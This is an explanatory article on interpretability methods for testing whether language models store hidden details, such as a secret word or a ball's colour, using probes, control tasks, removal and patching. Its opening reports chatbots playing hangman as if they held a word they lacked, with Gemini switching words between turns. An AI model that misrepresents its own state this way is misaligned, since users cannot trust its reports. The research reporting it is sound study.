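Baldelli and colleagues also played hangman with three commercial chatbots in November 2025. All three acted as if they had a word. When the researchers asked them to be honest about whether the word was written anywhere they could see, all three admitted that they had none. These admissions are weak evidence because they are also generated text, and the researchers had told the models to admit that they didn't have the word if they couldn't see it. That instruction made the answer very likely whatever had gone on inside the models. The stronger evidence for a missing word comes from the branches and the argument about identical text, neither of which relies on the model's account of itself.

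### Reasoning as a private store

In the chatbot session with Gemini 3, the interface displayed a summary of the model's reasoning, which gave "GALAXY" as the secret word in the first turn. When the player asked whether the word had an A, the new summary gave "JUNGLE" as the word, and Gemini answered that there was no A. The model seems to have chosen a word, written it in its reasoning, and lost it when the software removed that reasoning between turns. This is only one game, and the summary may not match the full reasoning, but it shows how a model can make a choice specific to one run and then lose it by the next turn.

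Hidden reasoning changes the argument from identical text. Two users may see the same reply, such as "I have a word in mind", while the hidden reasoning contains "planet" in one conversation and "python" in the other. The full texts then differ, so the hidden states can differ too. A researcher who sees only the replies might wrongly conclude that neither run had chosen a word. A researcher who tests a model with hidden reasoning by branching has to copy the reasoning along with the visible conversation.

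When Baldelli and colleagues kept all of the reasoning in the model's input, pass rates in hangman rose to between 82% and 98%. In the diagnosis task, pass rates were 54% to 82% for three of the models and 16% for the smaller Qwen3 model. That model often revealed the illness during the conversation, which the researchers counted as a failure even if the illness stayed the same.

Keeping all the reasoning makes the input grow quickly, so the researchers tried short private notes instead. After each reply, a separate step updated the notes with anything the model would need later, including the secret word, and the software added them to the input at the next turn. The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning. When this step rewrote the notes completely each time, the pass rates in hangman were 76% to 100%. Pass rates were lower when the models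 controlled when their notes were updated, and the smaller Qwen3 model passed only 12% of games.

Shanahan and colleagues had already suggested this remedy in a footnote, which mentions recording the object in a hidden monologue or in coded form in the visible conversation. After its admission, Gemini offered something like the coded record. It would print a hash of the word, a code that would let the player check at the end that the word hadn't changed.

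A model could also fix the colour of the ball in its reasoning, as long as later turns can access that reasoning. But the colour is then a stated detail, even though the user can't see the statement. A rich description from a model that reasons first may therefore reflect a detailed plan in words rather than a detailed scene in the hidden states.

### Finding the word that settles the outcome

The guessing games ask whether a secret exists at particular points in a conversation. Eric Bigelow and Tomer Ullman, who also worked on the studies of gaps in people's mental images, helped to develop a method that checks every point in a text. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, they and their colleagues first have the model write one answer, always taking the most likely token. They then go back to each token in that answer, replace it with each of the other likely tokens in turn, and let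 the model finish the text many times from there. This gives the probability of each final outcome at every position:

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid \text{text before } t)\; o_{t,w}$$

Here $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of outcomes if the token at position $t$ is $w$, and $o_t$ is the average of these distributions over all possible tokens at that position, weighted by their probabilities. The researchers call a token a forking token if that single token sharply changes the distribution.

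The formula shows how a commitment could form before any colour word. Suppose the next words are equally likely to be "a child" or "a clerk", and that the ball ends up red in 90% of the stories about a child and 10% of those about a clerk. The probability of red is 50% before those words (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) and either 90% or 10% after them. Sampling one phrase or the other therefore largely settles the colour, though neither phrase mentions it. Branches of the same run from that point would mostly agree on the colour, while branches of different runs often wouldn't, and this pattern distinguishes a commitment from a default.

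The researchers found sharp changes of this kind when they applied the method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. For one question about an actress, most continuations gave the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, after which almost all gave the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were words that obviously matter, such as the year in a question about the current British head of state. Others were spaces, punctuation marks, or a choice between "that" and "who". *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that with more samples the probabilities become smoother almost everywhere but the sharp changes remain, which suggests that these changes are not just noise from small samples.

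These results are evidence against the idea that a model always settles the outcome before it starts to write, but they don't show that it never does. The distribution over outcomes can stay the same for a long stretch between forking tokens. If one outcome has nearly all the probability during that stretch, the text has settled it well before stating it. Other research suggests that models writing verse can represent a rhyme several words before they reach it, so models may be able to commit to particular words early.

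These studies didn't track the colour of an object in an imagined scene, but the same method would work if a researcher recorded the colour in each continuation instead of the final answer. If a ball was red in 95% of continuations from one description and blue in 95% from another, the colour would have been settled in each case before the model named it. That wouldn't show whether the hidden states already represent a red ball or only represent words such as "fire station" that make red likely once the model has to name a colour.

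## How to test what a hidden state contains

To find out whether a model has stored a red ball or only words that make red likely, researchers have to examine the hidden states themselves, and their results can support claims of very different strength. For the ball's colour, the claims are:

1. A probe can decode the colour from the hidden state. To establish this, the probe has to name the right colour for descriptions it has not seen before.
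2. The hidden state predicts the colour better than the visible text does. The probe then has to beat a text-only baseline that reads the same description up to the same word.
3. The model uses the colour. Changing red to blue in the hidden state should make the model write "blue".
4. The model uses it as the colour of the ball, across varied tasks. The same change should also alter whether the model thinks the ball matches a tomato and what colour it gives in a French translation, and it should leave the table alone.

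Decoding a property with a probe does not establish that the model uses that property, though it is easy to write as if it did.

### Reading a property with a probe

The simplest probe is linear. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and $A$ has one row of weights for each colour. To score "red", the probe multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching weight in the red row, sums the products and adds a constant from $b$. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

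To train the probe, a researcher could collect a few thousand descriptions with different settings, stop each one before any colour word, and save the hidden state at the last token. The model then finishes each description, and the colour it writes becomes the label. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the probe assigns high probabilities to the right colours, while the model's weights stay fixed. The settings have to differ because, with a single fixed request, no probe could do better than always predicting the default colour.

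A probe's accuracy on its training examples is almost no evidence of what a hidden state contains. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a probe for four colours would have about 28,700 adjustable weights (7,168 for each colour), so it could fit even random labels on a few hundred examples. Researchers therefore test the probe on held-out examples, which must differ from the training examples in more than wording. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that an earlier paper's results were too high because examples built from the same source item appeared in both the training and the test data. In the ball scene, all continuations of one fire-station story would have to go into the same set, either training or test.

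### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe can pass a held-out test even if the hidden state contains nothing about colour. Suppose a researcher labels the word for each object in many short texts with that object's usual colour, such as red for "tomato" and yellow for "banana", and that four colours are equally common. The hidden state at "tomato" almost certainly identifies the word. A flexible probe can then learn from the labels that this word goes with red, in effect memorising a list. If 90% of the object words in the test texts also occurred in training, the list gets all of those right and a quarter of the rest by guessing:

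$$0.90 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0.25 = 0.925$$

Hewitt and Liang's control task helps detect whether a probe has merely memorised a label for each word. The researcher gives each word a random colour, perhaps blue for every "tomato" and green for every "banana", and trains the same kind of probe on the new labels. The model can't have stored these colours, because the researcher has just invented them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 92.5% on the real colours by memorising each word's colour scores 92.5% on the random ones too, so its selectivity is zero. A probe that scored 92% on the real colours and 50% on the random ones would have a selectivity of 42 points.

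Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy, and a probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3%. On the control task they scored 71.2% and 92.8%, so selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Shrinking the extra layer to 10 units raised that probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second but less selective, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

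Some researchers dispute how much a control task can prove. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" always gets the same random label, although in real text it can be a noun or a verb, so the control rewards memorising and bears little resemblance to language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its own probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective in the study, but another test had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states.

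Control tasks remain a standard check, and researchers adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when inserted into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position in the reasoning. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat this control.

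### Comparing a probe with a reader of the text

A selective probe may still rely on words in the description. If the description mentions a fire station, the model's hidden states will reflect that, and a probe for the ball's colour can learn that fire stations go with red balls. A text-only baseline tests for this by predicting the colour from the words alone.

Because the text determines the hidden states, a perfect reader of the text would always predict at least as well as a probe. A probe that outperforms the baseline therefore shows only that it predicts better than one particular reader. This still suggests that the model has already computed something that this reader could not work out.

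Kirin's results show that what a test finds in a hidden state depends heavily on the method used to read it. The study gave synthetic logic questions to a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. A probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer, and predicted whether the eventual answer would be right. Kirin measured how often a predictor scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

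| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in the words it wrote | 0.515 |
| Small language model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) trained to read the text | 0.552 |
| Simple reader based on word frequencies | 0.641 |
| Length of the prompt and of the required proof | 0.686 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa, another language model trained to read the text | 0.770 |

DeBERTa, which saw the same 48 tokens but no hidden states, did about as well as the probe. The difference of 0.012 is well within the margin of error, since only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong. A researcher who had compared the probe only with the word-frequency reader would have concluded that the hidden states held much more than the text. But DeBERTa's result depends on how the answers are labelled. When Kirin labelled each answer by the first final answer the model gave instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to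 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777. On a second, larger set of questions, the two again scored about the same.

Some of the probe's success came from recognising hard questions. To control for difficulty, Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question. In the second set, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, against 72% for DeBERTa and 75% for a word-frequency reader. So the hidden states contained information beyond the question's difficulty, but in this set the visible words did too.

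The same design would work for the ball. A researcher could take two runs of the same request, one that ends with a red ball and one with a blue ball, and stop both before the colour word. Using the same request holds the default constant. If someone reading the text up to that point can tell which run will have the red ball as often as a probe can, the test gives no evidence that the model has stored a colour as well as the words that suggest one, though it may have.

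### Translating hidden states into sentences

A probe can only assign labels that the researcher picked beforehand. Newer methods give a hidden state to a second language model, which describes it in ordinary sentences. This seems well suited to imagined scenes, since the second model could in principle describe a ball, its colour and any other details in the hidden state.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods of describing hidden states in words. Patchscopes inserts one hidden state into a new prompt and lets the model continue. LIT trains a model to answer questions about the hidden states of a whole text. Earlier researchers had tested both by asking for facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that saw the text but no hidden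 states. With Llama 3.1 8B, this model averaged 64% over six kinds of fact, compared with 64% for LIT and 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral 8B, it averaged 68%, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. A method could therefore do well on these benchmarks without reading anything from the hidden states that wasn't in the text.

The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from its hidden states, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method performed nearly as well as LIT on most of the six kinds of fact. A translator that seems to report a model's knowledge may therefore be recovering the input text and answering from its own knowledge.

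To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and trained one model on their biographies. The other model, the translator, never read them. When people's countries and tastes matched what their names suggested, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. It was right 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled these facts among the people, and never when they made up the countries, although the first model had learned them.

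They then reversed the set-up so that only the translator had information about the invented people. A faithful translation would have contained none of the facts, but LIT still gave between 12% and 45% of them correctly, depending on the kind of fact. Each kind had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, though the translator supplied those details too. The models were small by current standards, and most of the tasks were questions about facts, so better translators may do better.

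A model that translates hidden states into text can add details that the hidden state lacks, just as the original model can when it writes a description. Suppose the hidden state represents a ball and a table but not their colours, and the translator reports "a red ball on a walnut table". The report is fluent and specific, but the translator has filled in the colours, as people do when someone asks about clothes they never pictured. If both models have the same defaults, even a perfect match between the translation and the original model's later description is weak evidence that the hidden state contained the colours. A better test would use two models with different defaults. If the original model had learned from its training that balls are usually purple, and a translator that favours red reported purple, the colour would probably have come from the hidden state.

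### Alternatives that a decoder can work out

Decoding is harder to interpret when the property never appears in the output, such as a colour the model could have given the ball but didn't. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) lists three explanations for a successful reading. The hidden state may encode relations in the environment (here, the fire station), the model may have already computed the alternative ("red") while reading the prompt, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct it (by getting from fire stations to red). More than one of these can be true at once, and high accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

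Sion tested whether Gemma 4 31B, when choosing between two routes described in text, represents what lies on the route it rejects. A probe used the hidden state just before the answer to pick out a particular stop on the rejected route from six candidates. The maps came in pairs of slightly different versions, and the probe had to be right on both, which would happen about 2.8% of the time by guessing. It was right on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a predictor that used simple features of the text and the model's choice was right on 19.5%.

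This result is weaker evidence than it seems that Gemma had no such representation, because the probe was partly at fault. In later checks, it couldn't reliably identify even a stop that the prompt printed next to the chosen action. An improved version identified the rejected stop in up to 69% of pairs. But each map had only two stops at that distance, one on each route, so a decoder that recognised the chosen stop could identify the other by elimination. A decoder built to do this scored 82%. Similarly, if a user said that the ball was either red or blue and the model chose red, a probe that output "blue" might only be detecting "red" and ruling it out.

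In the last experiment, Sion changed which of two stops on the rejected route led onwards but kept the chosen route and the vectors for the two candidates identical, so the probe could no longer find the answer by elimination. It was right 52% of the time, where chance is 50%, although it had passed sensitivity tests on the chosen route. This is better evidence than the first failure because those tests showed that the probe could detect similar facts. It is still one exploratory result on one model and one kind of puzzle.

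### Removing a property

None of these readings shows that the model uses the colour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to remove a property from the hidden states and see whether the model's predictions suffer. Their method starts with a linear probe. If $w$ is a direction that the probe uses, scaled to length 1, the edited state is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

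For instance, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The researchers then trained a new probe to predict the property from the edited states and removed that probe's direction too, repeating this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Because any damage to a hidden state can hurt predictions, they compared the effect on predictions with that of removing the same number of random directions.

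The researchers applied this method to BERT, an older model that predicts words from the text on both sides. A probe identified detailed parts of speech with 90% accuracy, and removing this information cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Removing random directions cut it only to 56%, so BERT seems to use the information. A probe also located the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common label, but removing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. The researchers also conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the control supports this less well. Removing these relations reduced accuracy to 7% and removing random directions reduced it to 12%, so most of the damage came from deleting 738 directions of any kind.

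In those tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, which is closer to what a model does when it writes, removing information about where phrases begin and end lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, somewhat more than the random control did. A model may therefore rely on a property for one task and hardly at all for another. It may also have used the property at an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest BERT does with phrase boundaries.

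### Replacing a value

Removing the directions in the hidden state thought to encode the ball's colour can show that the model needed something in them. Replacing red with blue in those directions tests the more specific prediction that the model will write "blue" rather than just become less accurate.

The bluntest way is activation patching. The researcher copies a whole hidden state from a run with a blue ball into the same place in a run with a red ball. This also copies everything else at that position, including any police station that had made blue likely. Steering is narrower. It adds the average difference between blue and red runs, multiplied by a chosen strength $\alpha$:

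$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{blue}} - \mu_{\text{red}})$$

If the next colour word changes to "blue" and the table stays walnut, that is good evidence that the model uses something in this direction. A failed edit is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because if the model has already written "red", its attention can retrieve the word from other positions and undo the edit. Kirin tried steering the looped model along directions taken from probes, but the model's answers didn't improve. The model may not have been using the information, or the edits may have been the wrong size or in the wrong place.

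Successful interventions can also mislead, because they can create hidden states that the model never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states lie within a distance $r$ of the centre. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, about $1.41r$ from the centre. The researchers found unnatural states with all three popular methods they examined. Many of these states are harmless, because the unusual part does not affect later layers. Others can produce the expected answer by activating a pathway that the model would never have used by itself.

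A small example shows how. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 for red and −1 for blue, but no later layer reads it. The second number strongly affects the colour word, but in practice it is always 0. Copying the whole state from a blue run changes $(1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0)$, which has no effect. Now suppose a researcher replaces only the part along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

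$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{red}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{blue}} - v \cdot h_{\text{red}}\big)\,v = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1)$$

The second number is now −1, and the model writes "blue". The researcher got this result by giving a normally unused number a value that affects the output, although it looks as if they found where the model stores the colour.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a real case of this illusion from an earlier study by Makelov and colleagues. Patching one direction in an MLP reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP widened it by 8%. A much larger effect from a part than from the whole is a warning sign, but *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the two effects are exactly equal in Makelov and colleagues' toy example, so this comparison would miss the illusion there.

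It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the researchers knew which interventions depended on them. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The researchers trained a search for a direction that switched the answer. For the types of pathway that were easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of the search's successes relied mainly on planted pathways. Measuring how close an edited state was to natural ones didn't help identify these false successes.

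In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task showed such signs when the researchers deliberately kept the search away from the main signal. Liu and Chen's detector can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range, so the GPT-2 and Pythia figures may be too low. An intervention is most convincing when the edit is small, the researcher chose the direction before seeing its effect, and an equally large edit in a random direction does nothing.

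### From the next word to the ball

Even if an edit switches the model's answer from "red" to "blue", it may have changed only a representation of the next word, not of the ball's colour. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher can make one edit and then ask several questions separately, each from the same edited state, such as whether the ball would stand out on a blue carpet, which paint would hide a scratch on it, or what its colour is called in French. If the edit changed the model's representation of the ball's colour, all the answers should change appropriately, including those that contain no colour word. Researchers have combined probes with interventions in a similar way in models trained on board-game moves, where the rules provide an independent check on the answers.

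| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on held-out descriptions | A classifier can decode the colour | The probe may have learned the task, or the words alone may suffice |
| Control task | The probe does better on real labels than on random ones | The model may not use the colour |
| Text-only baseline | The hidden states give more than this reader gets from the text | A better reader might close the gap |
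| Translation into sentences | A second model can produce the detail when given the hidden state | The second model may have supplied the detail |
| Removal | The output depends on the removed directions | Those directions may also carry other properties |
| Replacement | The output changes as predicted | The edit may have activated an unnatural pathway, or changed only the next word |
| One replacement, varied tasks | The model uses the same representation for several purposes | Other kinds of detail may behave differently |

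## What models keep of a scene described to them

If language models store any details of a scene, they should store the ones stated in the text. Suppose we add a second person and more objects to the ball scene, so that a child and a clerk are in a room with a ball on the table, a mug on the shelf and a key in the drawer. The child knocks the ball off the table, and the clerk moves the mug to the drawer. Then a user asks what is in the drawer.

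A model that answers from a stored scene has to bind each object to its place, so that it puts the mug, rather than the key, on the shelf. When an object moves, the model has to update that binding and infer facts that the text doesn't state, such as that the mug is no longer on the shelf. Psychologists call a reader's representation of such facts a situation model. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) gives the example "the fish ate the worm", from which people can guess that the fish was hungrier beforehand and that the worm is now dead.

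Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, use a more exact notion from linguistics, the information state. This is the set of all situations that fit the text so far, and it gives every proposition $\phi$ one of three values:

$$I(\phi) = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } \phi \text{ holds in every situation in the set} \\ \text{false} & \text{if } \phi \text{ holds in none of them} \\ \text{unknown} & \text{if } \phi \text{ holds in some but not others} \end{cases}$$

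By the end of the extended scene, "the mug is in the drawer" is true, "the ball is on the table" is false, and "the ball is red" is unknown. A model whose hidden states matched this information state perfectly would therefore not represent the ball as having any particular colour.

### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas looked for information states in BART and T5, two language models trained on ordinary text. They first trained both models further on two kinds of short text. The first kind, Alchemy, begins with the amount and colour of the liquid in each of several beakers, followed by human-written instructions to drain, pour and mix the liquids. The second kind comes from TextWorld, a text-based game in which a player opens containers and picks things up. If the player takes a key out of a chest that held nothing else, the chest is empty, although the text doesn't mention this.

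A linear probe then read the hidden states at the words for an object and labelled propositions about that object. The researchers counted how often the probe got every fact about an object right, and how often it did so for the whole situation.

| Predictor | Alchemy, objects | Alchemy, situations | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
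| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Most common final state | 32.4% | 0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The probe beat every baseline, but on single beakers in Alchemy it was only about 11 points better than a probe on a network with random weights. Most of that score therefore reflects how easy the task was. The probe did better relative to the baselines on whole situations, though it still got nearly half the TextWorld situations wrong. Without the further training on games, T5 did almost as well on single objects (74.1% and 94.3%), so it seems to have learned most of what the probe found by training on ordinary text.

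To test whether this information affected the models' output, the researchers wrote pairs of texts about the same beakers. The first text ended by draining the first beaker, and the second ended by draining the second. The researchers took the hidden states from the first text and replaced those at the description of the second beaker with the corresponding states from the second text. Neither text had two empty beakers, but the combined states should represent two. About 75% of the instructions T5 generated from the combined states made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 38% and 29% from the unmixed states. For BART, the figure was 58%, compared with 20% and 16%.

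Unlike current chat models, BART and T5 read their input in both directions, so their hidden states at "the second beaker has 2 green" can reflect an instruction that comes three sentences later. In a chat model, the hidden states at "a mug on the shelf" are final before the model reads that the clerk moved the mug. To report the mug's new location, the model has to either store it at a later position or work it out when someone asks.

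### A board that appears only as a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent world representations*, trained a left-to-right variant of GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network had no prior knowledge of the rules or the board, and its input was only a sequence of moves. The moves implied the colour of each disc without stating it, and that colour could depend on many earlier moves.

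The researchers found that a nonlinear probe could read the board from the hidden states. A flexible probe might have learned to work out the board by itself, so the interventions matter more. *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a forum post about the study, describes how the researchers took a position and searched for changes to the hidden states that made the probes output a slightly different board. When the network continued from the edited states, it predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

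Editing a network can activate pathways that it never normally uses, but such a pathway would be unlikely to produce the legal moves for one particular board by coincidence. Later work also found a linear representation of the board, which makes it less likely that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board. These results are good evidence that a network trained only to continue sequences can represent a situation that its input never describes.

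The Othello result is weaker evidence about a chat model given a story. The Othello network was trained only on Othello games, and it could rarely predict a legal move without tracking the board. In a story about a ball and a mug, most of the words would be just as easy to predict if the model had stopped tracking the mug. Sion also points out that representing the current board is different from representing the boards that could follow from moves that have not been made.

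### Matching people to countries

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied a model closer to today's assistants, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Their texts described two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. A probe can easily detect that a text mentions Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru, but it is harder to read from the hidden states which person lives in which country.

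Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt had suggested how the model keeps the pairs apart. The hidden state at each word is roughly a sum of one vector for the word and another for the pair it belongs to:

$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_0, \qquad Z_{\text{Laos}} = g(\text{Laos}) + c_0$$

$$Z_{\text{Bob}} = f(\text{Bob}) + b_1, \qquad Z_{\text{Peru}} = g(\text{Peru}) + c_1$$

The vectors $b_0$ and $c_0$ together mark which person goes with which country. If a researcher exchanges only $b_0$ and $b_1$, the model answers that Alice lives in Peru. Feng and colleagues found that 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions carry this pairing information. They found these dimensions using texts about two people, but exchanging two people's values in them also switched the model's answers for texts about three.

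They then built a decoder that finds the names, countries, jobs and foods in the hidden states and assigns each fact to the name with the best-matching ticket. They trained it on simple sentences and tested it on short stories and Spanish translations. It got all six facts right in 97% of the simple texts, 55% of the stories and 26% of the translations. When asked directly, the model got all six right in 100%, 93% and 40%. Many of the decoder's failures were small, since the overlap between its facts and the true ones in the stories was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they matched people to facts using 50 random dimensions instead, the overlap fell to 0.32.

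A wrong description doesn't prove that the model failed to store the detail, because in some tests the hidden states were right when the output was wrong. When the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" before the simple texts, the model's answers were all correct in only 7% of cases, but the decoder was still completely correct in 98%. This is not very surprising, because a model needs the right answer to give the opposite one. In a more informative test, the researchers trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. The overlap between the model's answers and the truth was 0, while the decoder's was 0.68.

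The hidden states can also be wrong. In texts that gave people's genders and jobs, the model's answers tended to follow stereotypes even when the text contradicted them. The decoder was less biased than the answers but still biased, so stereotypes seem to affect the bindings themselves. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports another subspace that captures bindings in such texts. Its position differs from text to text, but its overall structure stays much the same when the researchers shuffle the text.

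Feng and colleagues call what they decoded a "latent world state". That name seems too strong, since the text stated all six facts. The ticket vectors show that the model organises those facts by person, which the strict text-and-defaults view doesn't predict. They don't show that the model represents anything in the scene beyond what the text stated. The method was also noisy with three people and didn't clearly separate the second person from the third.

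### How a model finds what goes with what

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined how models look up a binding when a question requires it. Take the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The lookup works roughly like this:

1. While the model processes each clause, the hidden state at the clause's last name or food collects information about both.
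2. At the end of the question, the middle layers build up a pointer to the answer in the hidden state of the final token.
3. The next layers follow the pointer through attention and bring back "tea".

The pointer can take three forms. A positional pointer leads to the fourth clause, whatever it contains. A lexical pointer leads to the clause with Tim in it. A reflexive pointer leads directly to the word "tea". Models need reflexive pointers for questions such as "Who loves tea?", because the hidden state at "Tim" is complete before "tea" appears and can't contain it.

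To find out which pointer a model uses, the researchers ran the model on a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the hidden state of the final token from this run into the run on the first text, just before the lookup. If the copied pointer means "second clause", the answer should be "jam". If it means "the clause with Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it means "the word pie", the answer should be "pie".

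Models used all three. With 20 clauses, the positional pointer worked well for the first and last, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others came from clauses nearby. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the pointers in a formula for the score of the answer in clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

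Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the three pointers lead to, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is a bell curve, which spreads some of the score to neighbouring clauses and is widest in the middle of the list. The weights and the width depend on where in the list each pointer leads. On one task with Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A version with only an exact positional pointer reached 0.44, slightly worse than treating every clause as equally likely.

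The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In a test on Gemma 2 2B with 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses, the lexical pointer weakened, and the positional pointer almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. If a long story introduces twenty people and what each one carries, the model is therefore most likely to mix up people introduced near each other in the middle.

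A pointer to "the fourth clause" gives a position in the text, not where anyone stands in the room. Models can therefore answer many questions about who has what by looking up the relevant words in the description, without representing the room.

### Where the mug is after it moves

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested texts in which objects move, whereas in the texts discussed above, what each person loved stayed the same. Each text listed the contents of seven boxes, then described objects being added, removed or moved between boxes, and ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". Being in a box is a very simple spatial relation, but researchers can test for it precisely with a probe.

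If the model keeps an up-to-date record of the whole scene, its hidden state at the final "the" should reveal where every object is. The researchers trained one set of linear probes to identify the box holding each object, and another to tell only whether the object was in the box named in the phrase. In CodeLlama-13B, the first set stayed below 30% accuracy on objects that the text had mentioned, where chance is about 12%. The second set reached almost 90%, where chance is 50%. The model seems to gather a box's contents when completing a phrase about that box, rather than keep all seven boxes up to date. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but linear probes could usually detect whether an object was in the named box.

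Tang and colleagues also looked for traces of each change at the words that describe it. In a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect at both "jar" and "2" that the jar was gone from Box 2. The researchers then erased what the probes had detected, one position at a time. Erasing it at "jar" made the model list the jar again, while erasing it at "2" had no effect. So both hidden states contained the information, but the model used only the one at the object.

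If the model marks the jar itself as removed, rather than the jar's place in Box 2, it should leave out the jar everywhere. The researchers tested this prediction with 300 texts for each of three situations that ordinary tests do not cover.

| Situation | Object wrongly left out, CodeLlama-13B | Object wrongly left out, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
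| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

When the researchers erased the removal mark in texts where the model had made the first or second error, the missing object came back in 59% to 74% of cases. In the ball scene, the missing object would be a second ball in the drawer. After the child takes the ball from the table, the model might describe the drawer as if it had no ball either.

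These results differ from those from Othello, where the hidden states contained the whole board. Tang and colleagues suggest an explanation for a similar difference between their results and those from small models trained on artificial tasks. In the box texts, the answer is always a word that has already appeared, and each sentence names the object it affects, so the model can find the answer by looking back. An Othello move changes discs that it doesn't name. Stories are more like the box texts, because they usually name what moves. The larger model made fewer errors, and current models may make fewer still, especially if they write out intermediate steps, in which case part of the record is in the text rather than the hidden states.

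### Good answers from an inconsistent map

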